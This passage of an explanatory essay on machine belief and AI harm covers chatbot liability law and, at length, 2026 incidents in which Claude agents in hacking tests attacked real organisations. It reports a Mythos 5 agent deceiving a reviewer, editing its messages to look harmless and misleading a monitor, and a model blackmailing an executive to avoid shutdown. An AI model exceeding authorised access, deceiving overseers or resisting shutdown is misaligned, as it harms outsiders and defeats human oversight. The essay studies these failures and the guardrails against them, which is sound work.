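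The judge ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the summary as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors and what he already knew. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, and he admitted he had suffered no loss. As a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and he had no evidence that anyone there did. It wasn't enough that the company knew its model sometimes made mistakes.

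Where the law required knowledge, the judge considered whether the company had it. Whether ChatGPT represented the accusation as false played no part in the decision. The result also supports Saba's argument in one respect, because Riehl wasn't gullible and little harm followed. But Riehl had the real documents to check against, and the pastor with the embolism presumably had nothing similar.

The same question about the company's knowledge arises in a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning when he used ChatGPT, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Raine's parents, by contrast, allege that the company's systems had detected how much danger their son was in. If a court accepts that, a system's functional belief that a user is in danger could matter in court,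 but only as evidence of what the company knew or should have known.

### Who needs the machine to have a mind?

In one American case, the people who argued that a chatbot was dangerous also argued that it had no intentions. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued Character Technologies, whose chatbots play fictional characters. The company argued that the chatbots' output was speech, which the US Constitution protects. In May 2025 the judge said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, at least at that stage. Tech Justice Law, which helped to bring the case, reads the decision more strongly, as a ruling that the output was not protected speech because it lacked "the human intention required for expression".

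The judge also let the family treat the chatbot app as a product, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). In many American states a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, so plaintiffs don't have to prove what it knew. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury could hear the case. Raine's parents take the same approach in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, where the first two claims are for strict product liability, one for the design of ChatGPT and one for failing to warn people about it.

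The European Union has legislated a similar rule in its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces one from 1985 and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses. The injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless or that the product knew or believed anything. If the system's complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it, provided she shows that it is likely.

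Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial update can count as a new product. The directive covers medically recognised harm to psychological health, which could matter to people who allege that a chatbot drove them into delusions. It doesn't cover damage to reputation, so a European in Walters's position would have to sue under another law.

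Knowledge does matter in one defence. Unless national law rules it out, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is what experts anywhere could have found out, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. OpenAI would have trouble using this defence for a flattering model, because it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April release.

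It is less certain whether a false answer counts as a defect. According to the directive's preamble, information is not a product, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had printed advice to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a painful skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that its answers are information too. An injured user could reply that a newspaper prints the same advice for everybody, whereas a chatbot is a machine that produces each answer for the person asking, and that the defect is in the machine. The directive doesn't settle this dispute.

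## Claude's attacks on real systems in 2026: does belief change behaviour?

A language-model agent can act on its own mistakes, whereas a chatbot's false answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. Between July and September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which Claude agents attacked real organisations during tests that the company had intended as simulations. Researchers later resumed these runs from particular moments, after changing what the agent had read, to check whether an agent's beliefs affected what it did.

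The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, a standard way to measure hacking skill. The agent has to find a piece of secret text, the flag, on a made-up company's computer. The agents were told that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. They also weren't given a list of systems they could attack. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products, as testers usually do to measure a model's full ability, so the incidents are poor evidence of what those products would do.

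In each of four incidents, a Claude model got into outsiders' computer systems without permission. Between them, the models took login details and personal data and deleted a user's account. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three of the incidents. The company had searched about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI reported a break-in by its own models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

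### A plan of nearly 1,900 actions

The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which took nearly 1,900 actions in a single run. It set out to reach the made-up company's computers by publishing harmful software on a public site. The site required an account, which required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number.

| Actions | Subgoal | Result | Next move |
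|---|---|---|---|
| 85–300 | Get an email address | Many providers tried without success | Look for a phone number |
| 300–560 | Get a phone number, or money to pay for one | Failed | Go back to looking for an email provider |
| 1395–1450 | Publish the software | 15 outside computers installed it | Use login details that one of them leaked |
| 1685–1881 | Publish a second version of the attack | Time ran out | None |

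Mythos 5 could tell a refused registration from an accepted one, and it noticed when other computers installed its software. It abandoned routes that failed and built on those that worked. Saba doubted that a language model could tell when it had finished a subgoal, but this one could, so the truth premise is false of it in the sense that Saba's argument about plans requires.

His premise about plans also fails here, because the model was trying to find a flag, not to cause harm. It never found the flag. The 15 computers probably all belonged to security firms that install new software to check it for danger. The model entered one firm's database, but had no information that the firm existed until the firm's scanner ran the software.

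Yet throughout the run Mythos 5 kept falsely stating that its surroundings were simulated. The baker with her jar of salt could likewise insist the whole time that she is on a stage set, and her beliefs about the jar would still be good enough to ruin the cake. It is harder to say whether she really believes she is on a stage set, or whether Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation.

### Three models, three responses

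The other two incidents in the July post involved Claude Opus 4.7 and an unreleased research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The three models described their targets quite differently in their written reasoning.

| Model | What it wrote about the target | What it did | What it did in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Carried on until time ran out | Dropped its original route only after an unambiguous statement that the target was real |
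| Opus 4.7 | A real company, but part of the exercise | Attacked until the company's system stopped responding | Mostly held back after a notice that forbade access |
| Research model | Simulated, and later real | Stopped when it recognised a real company | Usually carried on from the same point |

In a *rerun*, the model is given the record of the original run up to a chosen action and continues from there. Researchers can edit the record first, and can repeat the rerun many times because the model's choices are partly random. In longer reruns, another model simulates the replies from outside systems, so nothing reaches the internet.

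Opus 4.7 had failed to find the flag on its intended target when it came across a real company with nearly the same name. It wrote that the company's website was real and was part of the exercise. When Anthropic interrupted the run at various points to ask questions, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to enter the system. When the researchers then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission didn't extend that far.

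The researchers then changed what Opus 4.7 had read shortly before the attack.

| Information added | Any contact with the real company's system | More serious actions, such as changing data or getting past a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

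More proof that the company was real had almost no effect on Opus 4.7's behaviour, which is unsurprising because the model already believed it was. Information about permission changed its behaviour a lot. So its belief about permission did guide what it did, but it had adopted that belief without checking. In reruns of the original events, its reasoning considered who owned the system or had authorised the attack only 1.5% of the time.

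The research model checked more extensively whether it was on the real internet. Partway through its run, the computer it was attacking shut down on a timer. The model searched for it, reached the internet, and used about 50,000 tokens on reasoning and tests before deciding that it was in a sealed copy of the whole internet. It then broke into a neighbouring system that it believed was another competitor's target, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

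In July Anthropic had presented this as cautiously encouraging, since the newest of the three models was the one that stopped. The reruns made it look more like luck. The researchers restarted the model from the moment when it had recognised the company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed away only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. But if whatever made it continue once would make it continue again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

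Even so, the research model's behaviour did depend on what it took to be real. It never backed away when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. It always backed away when they began its next piece of reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. These effects are large, but writing a conclusion into a model's reasoning is a crude way to change its beliefs.

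It also mattered whether the model had an acceptable way to give up. In another set of reruns, the instructions said that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. These reruns started from the point where the model discovered that its target had gone, and it gave up within four turns every time. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to quit after accidentally cutting off its own target, but the command for quitting didn't work. The model tried seven more times over the rest of the run, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's computer.

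### The claim that Anthropic withdrew

The July post attributed the attacks to Claude's "false belief" that everything it could reach was part of the exercise. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that gives a model tools and passes messages to and from it.) On this account, the agents were like the flight software on the 737 MAX, which did roughly what its designers wanted but acted on wrong information.

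Critics outside Anthropic objected that nobody had a reliable way to tell what a model believed. Anthropic had relied mainly on the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write out before acting, which can leave out things that affect the action. The critics suspected that the models had adopted whatever belief let them keep working on the task. They suggested inserting the thought that the target was real and checking whether the attack stopped. They also pointed out that each of the three models had faced a different test, so the newest one's stopping couldn't show that it was better behaved.

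By September Anthropic had run experiments of this kind and withdrawn the claim, writing, "In retrospect, we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It now thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and that the models had been reckless, meaning willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It still found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the assigned one or had tried to hide what they were doing.

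### Showing Mythos 5 the evidence again

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs that it was on the real internet, Anthropic took the results of the model's actions and showed each to a fresh copy that had seen nothing else from the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and hadn't raised the question for the other 27%.

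The comparison isn't quite fair to Mythos 5, because the fresh copies hadn't read the instruction that said there was no internet access. An agent that trusts its instructions should need more evidence than an agent that has none, but it shouldn't need an unlimited amount. Suppose the instruction makes a simulation 99 times as likely as the real internet, and each realistic result is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Mythos 5 had hundreds of realistic results. Seven would be enough to make the real internet more likely than a simulation, because together they multiply the odds in its favour by 2⁷, or 128.

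Anyone who assumes a good enough simulation can explain away any result. A defender of the model could do this by saying that the results weren't independent, since such a simulation would produce all of them. Mythos 5 made much the same assumption when it wrote at one point that this was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". The research model, which at least ran tests, did somewhat better. It described 31% of the evidence from its period of doubt as signs of the real internet, while fresh copies described 66% that way.

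The next experiment started at action 67, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the harmful software. The researchers edited what it had just read to make the setting look more real or more fake, then let it continue for five turns. With more realistic evidence, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed near 45%. In one rerun, it wrote that the site looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

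The model's beliefs may still have affected its behaviour, because saying that a target *might* be real doesn't mean thinking that it probably is. Perhaps the new evidence raised the model's estimate of the chance that the target was real from 1% to 10% in most reruns, and it would have stopped only at 50%. The next result fits that possibility. When the researchers added a line stating that the site was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued with its original route. In 22% of those reruns, however, it searched for a simulated site where it could publish the software instead.

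A model is still reckless if it stops only when it is nearly certain that its target is real. If harming a stranger is 19 times as bad as abandoning the task for no reason, the model should stop once the chance that the target is real exceeds 5%. At action 81 the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that the target was real, and it answered 5%. They pointed out that it had said it wouldn't take the step if the target were real, and asked why it was going ahead. It replied that 5% had been a lazy hedge and that the true figure was 1% or 2%, if that.

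It had learned nothing new about the target in between, only that the 5% risk had become awkward. It often did the same when researchers asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted. In 56% of cases it switched to saying that the environment was certainly simulated, and it stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%.

Its answers also shifted as the run went on. Shortly after it chose its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect the real world. By action 250 the figure had dropped to about 15%, and it was near zero when the model published the software. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. (Other models did most of the grading in these experiments, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't check every judgement by hand. They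 trust comparisons between conditions, such as 27% against 13%, more than any single percentage.)

Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's activations into English descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote that the setting was simulated, a description suggested that the setting was real. These descriptions might reflect a doubt that the model never expressed. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result weak evidence on its own.

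The model's behaviour depended surprisingly heavily on what it had read most recently. Without a reminder to touch only the systems named in its task, it never stopped. When the researchers inserted the reminder immediately before the model's next action, it stopped 90% of the time, but when it had taken three turns of its own since the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. The model could still read the reminder after three turns, so it hadn't lost the information, but a few more steps of its own plan had weakened the reminder's effect.

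### The attack on a British test

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. This time the testers had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, again with the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise by seven models. In ten of those runs, the agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

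In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a stranger's open-source project and used deception to try to get it approved. A human reviewer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The agent was adapting to what another person suspected, which requires some representation of what that person has noticed.

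The agent behaved this way partly because the exercise was hard and, in some runs, the instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. But UK AISI notes that the agent sometimes did so even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. In August the institute couldn't say how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

Its follow-up came out on 23 October. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) introduced the work for general readers, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gave the full results. Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers had Mythos 5 write such a summary just before it submitted the harmful code, and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. Then they added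 up to 16 clarifications, including that the agent was on the live public internet, that the maintainer (the person who runs the project) had no connection to the exercise, and that the attack would affect real people.

Starting from each version of the summary, the researchers let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator standing in for the internet, and separately asked it about the situation. With about four clarifications, the model answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. It carried on attacking anyway, and did so in all 25 reruns even with all 16 clarifications.

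The researchers then added a section that called the maintainer a real outsider and told the agent not to attack. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 reruns, or 12%. As with Opus 4.7, a direct prohibition was much more effective at stopping the attack than facts about who would get hurt.

Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in only three models, all made by Anthropic. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but it also wrote more often that somebody might be testing its behaviour, which may be why it behaved well.

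The researchers also collected the reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and identified 15 that were plainly bad. In 90% of its answers to this question, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the testers, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. In about a third of its answers, it argued that the exercise had to have a solution, so the person it was attacking must be part of that solution. This argument assumes that the attack was the intended route, which is what it had to show.

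Every bad reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also gave more bad reasons than Anthropic's less capable models did, so incompetence alone is an unlikely explanation. As its attack went on, it became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated. Yet in 18 of the 25 reruns with all the clarifications, another model judged that the new evidence since the summary counted against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise. It found evidence for a connection in only one rerun.

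These reruns began partway through an attack, so Mythos 5 may have been continuing one it wouldn't have started. To check this, Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 new simulated exercises, in which the agent began with a summary of failed attempts at the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for the newer Claude Opus 5. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly mentioned practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as being unable to open an account. Opus 5 mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or outside the task.

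Facts about what would work therefore influenced Mythos 5 much more than facts about who would get hurt. A system like this can understand its surroundings accurately and still be dangerous, because it uses that knowledge mainly to find a way to achieve its goal.

### When a model says that a scenario is real

An earlier Anthropic study seemed to show a much closer link between belief and behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues put models in charge of a fictional company's email. A model could learn that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test.

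Believing the situation was real may have made the model more willing to blackmail, but the researchers' comparison doesn't establish this. They sorted runs by whether the model wrote that the situation was real, and it may have written that because it was already going to blackmail. Suppose that in 40 of 100 runs a model will blackmail the executive whatever it writes, and that it calls the situation real in 36 of them. In the other 60 it will never blackmail the executive, and it calls the situation real in 24. The table shows what a researcher would then find.

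| What the model says | Runs | Runs with blackmail | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| It is a test | 40 | 4 | 10% |

The invented rates look like the published ones, although in this example the statement has no effect on the behaviour. Editing the evidence avoids this problem because the researchers decide which runs get the realistic evidence. The model's existing inclinations are then about equally common in both groups, so any difference in behaviour comes from the evidence. When Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 at action 67, the model's statements changed a great deal but its behaviour hardly changed.

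The same caution applies to a more recent result. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 through 150 simulated capture-the-flag runs in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area, and it did something severely harmful in 82% of them. In every one of those harmful runs it wrote that at least part of the situation was fake. In 24% of them it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. Perhaps the model attacked because it thought that nobody would get hurt. It might equally have been looking for an excuse. (It was also right that the setting was simulated, which makes its conclusion harder to criticise.)

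The two correlations run in opposite directions. Opus 4 behaved worse when it said that the situation was real, whereas Mythos 5 did harm only when it said that something was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues draw a distinction that may explain this. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it concludes that nobody will be hurt, while one that thinks somebody is testing its conduct has a reason to behave well. A model's remark that it is in a test can mean either, so the remark doesn't by itself predict what the model will do.

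### False belief, biased belief or a belief that barely matters

There are three main possible explanations for what went wrong with Mythos 5. It may simply have believed something false, as a soldier might fire live ammunition that he thinks is blank. Its wish to finish the task, or whatever functions as a wish in a language model, may have biased its belief. Or it may have had a fairly accurate picture of the situation that had little effect on what it did.

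Simple false belief explains why the model mostly stopped when it learned unambiguously that the site was real. It also fits the instructions, which said there was no internet access. But it doesn't explain why fresh copies of the model read the same evidence so differently, or why its estimate fell from 5% to 2% when somebody asked an awkward question. An honest but mistaken belief should weaken as evidence against it builds up, but the model's grew firmer.

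A biased belief accounts for those facts better, and it also explains why the bad reasons in the AISI study all favoured continuing. Anthropic has some evidence about where the bias came from. While developing Mythos 5, it tried training exercises that made a task impossible and rewarded the model for accepting this. It left them out of the released version, partly because its staff found the model more pleasant to use without them. Later it trained a half-trained version of Mythos 5 further, using a broader set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, this model averaged about 2.8 in simulated tests and the released one about 4.1. Anthropic now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake, though it hasn't found a single root cause.

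Bias alone does not easily explain the AISI reruns. Mythos 5 kept attacking when it was started from summaries, even though, when asked, it said on the basis of those same summaries that the attack would harm a real person. These results favour the view that the belief barely guided its actions. One could reply that the model believed one thing when answering the question and another when working on the task, because the question directed its attention to the facts about the maintainer. Similarly, a man who knows that his brother is allergic to nuts may still cook for him with peanut oil because he is thinking about the recipe.

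That reply has some support, since Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as it went further into the attack. But the reply also shows that a model's answers may reveal little about what it will do. A functional belief has to guide what a system does. If "this person is real" affects a model's answers but not its attack, it is a functional belief about how to answer questions, and something else is guiding the attack.

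Mythos 5 probably acted as it did both because its beliefs about the setting were biased and because it gave too little weight to the chance that they were wrong. The research model had a similar bias, but its actions depended more on what it took to be real. Opus 4.7 mainly had an unexamined belief about permission. Looking for one diagnosis that covers all three would be a mistake, especially as each incident involved very few runs.

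Better information is not always enough to prevent harm. It would have stopped the machines at Knight Capital and on the 737 MAX, but giving Mythos 5 better information about who it was attacking often changed only what it said. Prohibitions worked better, and cutting off its internet access would have prevented the attacks whatever the model believed.

An agent's biased belief can also mislead its monitor. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a language model, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

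## Scientist AI: a proposed system with beliefs and no goals

Saba and Searle held that a machine without beliefs can't be dangerous in the way a hostile person can. Their view leaves open whether very good beliefs would make a machine dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, thinks they needn't. Saba joked that the "god fathers" of AI had never heard of beliefs, desires and intentions. Bengio is one of the three researchers usually given that title, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). He wants to build a machine that has beliefs but no desires or intentions.

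Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system called *Scientist AI* in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that people could lose control of an AI system only if it had all three of intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may have intelligence and goals but can't move to act on them. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it could only give probabilities.

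They define a goal as a preference for one outcome in the world over another. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to forecast rain by matching its probabilities to past records has no preference between rain and sunshine. Under their definition, it would have a goal even if its designers only gave rain twice the weight of sunshine in training.

### How it would form beliefs

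The design has two parts. The first, which Bengio and colleagues call a world model, generates theories of cause and effect to explain the data. (Richens and colleagues used the term more narrowly, for estimates of what each action leads to.) The second, the inference machine, takes a question with its context (*X*) and a possible answer (*Y*), and returns the probability that *Y* is true given *X*. It keeps no memory from one question to the next.

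Saba complained that language models can't tell fact from fiction because they treat all text alike. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a step meant to change that by relabeling every source before training starts. If a developer writes in their notes that an update is safe, the training data would record that *the developer wrote* that it is safe. Whether the update is safe becomes a separate, hidden fact, and the system has to estimate its probability. The developer's wish to finish on time is another hidden fact that might explain the note. Only things like direct measurements and proofs enter the data as true.

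Scientist AI is meant to explain what people write instead of imitating it. People's writing reflects their aims, including staying alive, and a model that learns to imitate that writing may pick up those aims.

The resulting probabilities would be functional beliefs, though Searle would say that the system believed nothing.

### Checking another system's action

Bengio's team hopes to use Scientist AI as a *guardrail*, a check on what other AI systems propose to do. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the patch is for an online shop, and the agent has instructions not to disrupt customers. The check would go like this:

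1. The world model works out what the instruction could plausibly mean. It might rule out only a crash, or slow pages as well.
2. It proposes theories about the patch and weighs them by how simple they are and how well they fit the evidence.
3. The inference machine estimates the probability that the patch will break the instruction on at least one plausible reading.
4. Ordinary code compares this probability with a limit that people have set, and blocks the patch if the probability is too high.

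Suppose there are two theories. On the first, the patch works as its developer says, and the chance of disruption is 1%. On the second, it clashes with the shop's old database, and the chance is 30%. The second theory takes three more bits of information to state. Each extra bit halves a theory's starting probability, so the second starts out eight times less likely than the first. But a test log shows an odd delay, which the second theory predicts twice as well. That leaves the first theory four times as likely, or 80% against 20%, and the probability of disruption is

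0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.068

If the limit is 5%, the guardrail blocks the patch. A system that used only the more likely theory would have reported 1% and allowed the patch. Ordinary training often produces such systems, because a model that relies on one good explanation scores as well as a model that considers several.

Blocking an action can be risky too. The 2026 version of the guardrail therefore compares the odds of harm if the action goes ahead with the odds if it doesn't. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of disrupting the shop while it stays unpatched. The odds of disruption are then about 0.11 without the patch and 0.07 with it, so the guardrail should let the agent install the patch.

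This design might have helped with Mythos 5, whose written claim that everything was simulated misled Anthropic's monitor. A guardrail should be harder to mislead if it records such a claim only as something the agent wrote and separately estimates whether it is true.

### What LawZero has published

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the idea. By late 2026 it had published several papers but had not released Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models. Patriquin found that in July it had about 40 staff and hadn't decided what it would eventually sell. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. Some of this will pay for an office in Berlin and a computing partnership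 in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

The main publication so far, the 2026 safety argument, is a mathematical argument about a system that nobody has built. The relabelling step exists only as a list of requirements. The short-term plan from 2025 was to adapt an existing language model as a guardrail. That guardrail would lack much of the protection, because the model would have learned by imitating people.

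### People can act on the answers

An honest machine would also answer a poisoner's questions honestly. The 2025 proposal mentions weapons and propaganda as possible misuses, and the 2026 argument excludes deliberate misuse. When someone misuses the machine as a tool, the user supplies the goal and the machine's knowledge makes it dangerous.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested whether removing knowledge reduces this danger in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which an automatic filter had removed documents it linked to dangerous biology. The filtered models knew much less about that subject but did about as well as the others on unrelated ones. They also resisted relearning it when trained further on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over ten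 times what earlier safeguards could withstand.

But when O'Brien, Casper and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. A model's ignorance therefore protects people only from users who also lack the information, and a model with a search tool may be able to find it for those users.

Filtering also conflicts with the purpose of Scientist AI, which is to understand as much as possible. A guardrail that knew nothing about poisons would have trouble recognising a recipe for one. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving researchers narrow versions that know only the researchers' own field. This would limit what those tools know, but the guardrail would still need broad knowledge. Their main proposed safeguard against misuse is a second copy of Scientist AI that checks each answer before anyone sees it.

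Answers can also change what they describe. If a trusted system announces that a bank has a 90% chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast accurate. If it announces 5%, they may leave their money in, which makes that forecast accurate too. Accuracy alone can't determine which forecast to publish, and a system that could choose between them would have real power. The 2025 proposal is to ask the system what would happen if nobody read its answer. This removes the choice, but the answer may be wrong once people do read it. In the 2026 version, separate code chooses between such forecasts using rules that people can inspect.

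### Putting the predictor in a loop

A user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by writing a fairly simple program. The program would repeatedly query Scientist AI about what someone pursuing a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, and include the result in the next query. Scientist AI would still have no preferences, but the combined system would be goal-directed, and capable if the predictions were good. Representing the truth isn't enough to make a machine pursue harm, but it provides most of what someone would need to build a machine that does.

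Bengio and colleagues describe this loop themselves. They would again use a second copy as a guardrail, and they say technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. Whoever builds the loop has to leave the guardrail on for it to help, and someone with a stolen copy presumably wouldn't.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the organization is now researching how to build agents on top of the predictor. The goal of such an agent would be in code that people can read, whereas nobody can simply look up goals that an agent learned in training. This is an advantage, but people can read a goal and still not notice what it omits.

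### Goals that nobody intended

The predictor might also acquire a goal by accident. For example, engineers might train a traffic forecaster by scoring how accurately it predicts tomorrow's traffic. The forecaster could raise its score by issuing forecasts that send everyone down the same road, because traffic is easy to predict when the forecast controls it. Training might then favour forecasters that steer drivers.

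LawZero's remedy is to train the predictor only on a fixed set of past data and never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence invariance*. If engineers score a traffic forecaster on last year's records, it can't raise its score by influencing anyone. It can still predict how drivers will react to a forecast, just as it can predict what a liar will say.

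Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by chance, so the 2026 argument puts a limit on the probability:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group with about the same training score, before training favours any of them. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on whether the real ones are small.

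Bengio and colleagues think *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a plot succeeds only if the guardrail wrongly passes 20 actions. If each error independently had a one in ten chance, the probability of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But errors often have a common cause. A guardrail that was wrong about who owned a network could pass all 20 actions because of that one mistake. The team replies that such a pattern of errors is still rare among possible predictors, whatever causes it, and that nothing in training favors it. This is plausible but needs testing, and LawZero has proposed experiments.

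The limit covers only hidden goals, not mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it does not protect against accidents like the 737 MAX crashes.

### What the impossibility result proves

A predictor without goals might still fail to report what it believes. Researchers call the problem of getting a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its trainers can't check, *eliciting latent knowledge*. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues count an answer as honest if it is the one the system considers most probable.

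One of their examples is a system that learns to judge whether computer programs are correct. An engineer marks its answers and is always right during training. Later, the system meets a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The table compares a system that honestly reports its own judgement with an *evaluation simulator*, which predicts the engineer's judgement, assuming both systems can spot the bug.

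| Program | Truth | Engineer's verdict | Honest answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no bugs | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Simple, obvious bug | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Complicated, subtle bug | Faulty | Correct | Faulty | Correct |

If training includes only simple programs, the two systems get identical marks. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may then produce the simulator if the marks follow the evaluator's best guess, the evaluator would go wrong somewhere outside training, and the training method doesn't favor one system over another that performs equally well. They also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and a system can learn to predict them, every system that gets the best possible marks is a simulator.

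The first theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, which is less than the title suggests. It gives no probability that training will go wrong, and it does not cover methods that examine a system's internal activity, as probes do, or that favour honest systems for some other reason, such as simplicity.

Friedl and colleagues say that their results apply equally to systems like Scientist AI that aren't agents. Having no goals doesn't exempt Scientist AI, because the simulator doesn't need any. But the theorems don't show that Scientist AI must fail. They assume an evaluator who marks the answers, and LawZero's design has none for hidden facts. Its training is also meant to favor a single answer to each question, since only one probability is correct given the data and the starting assumptions.

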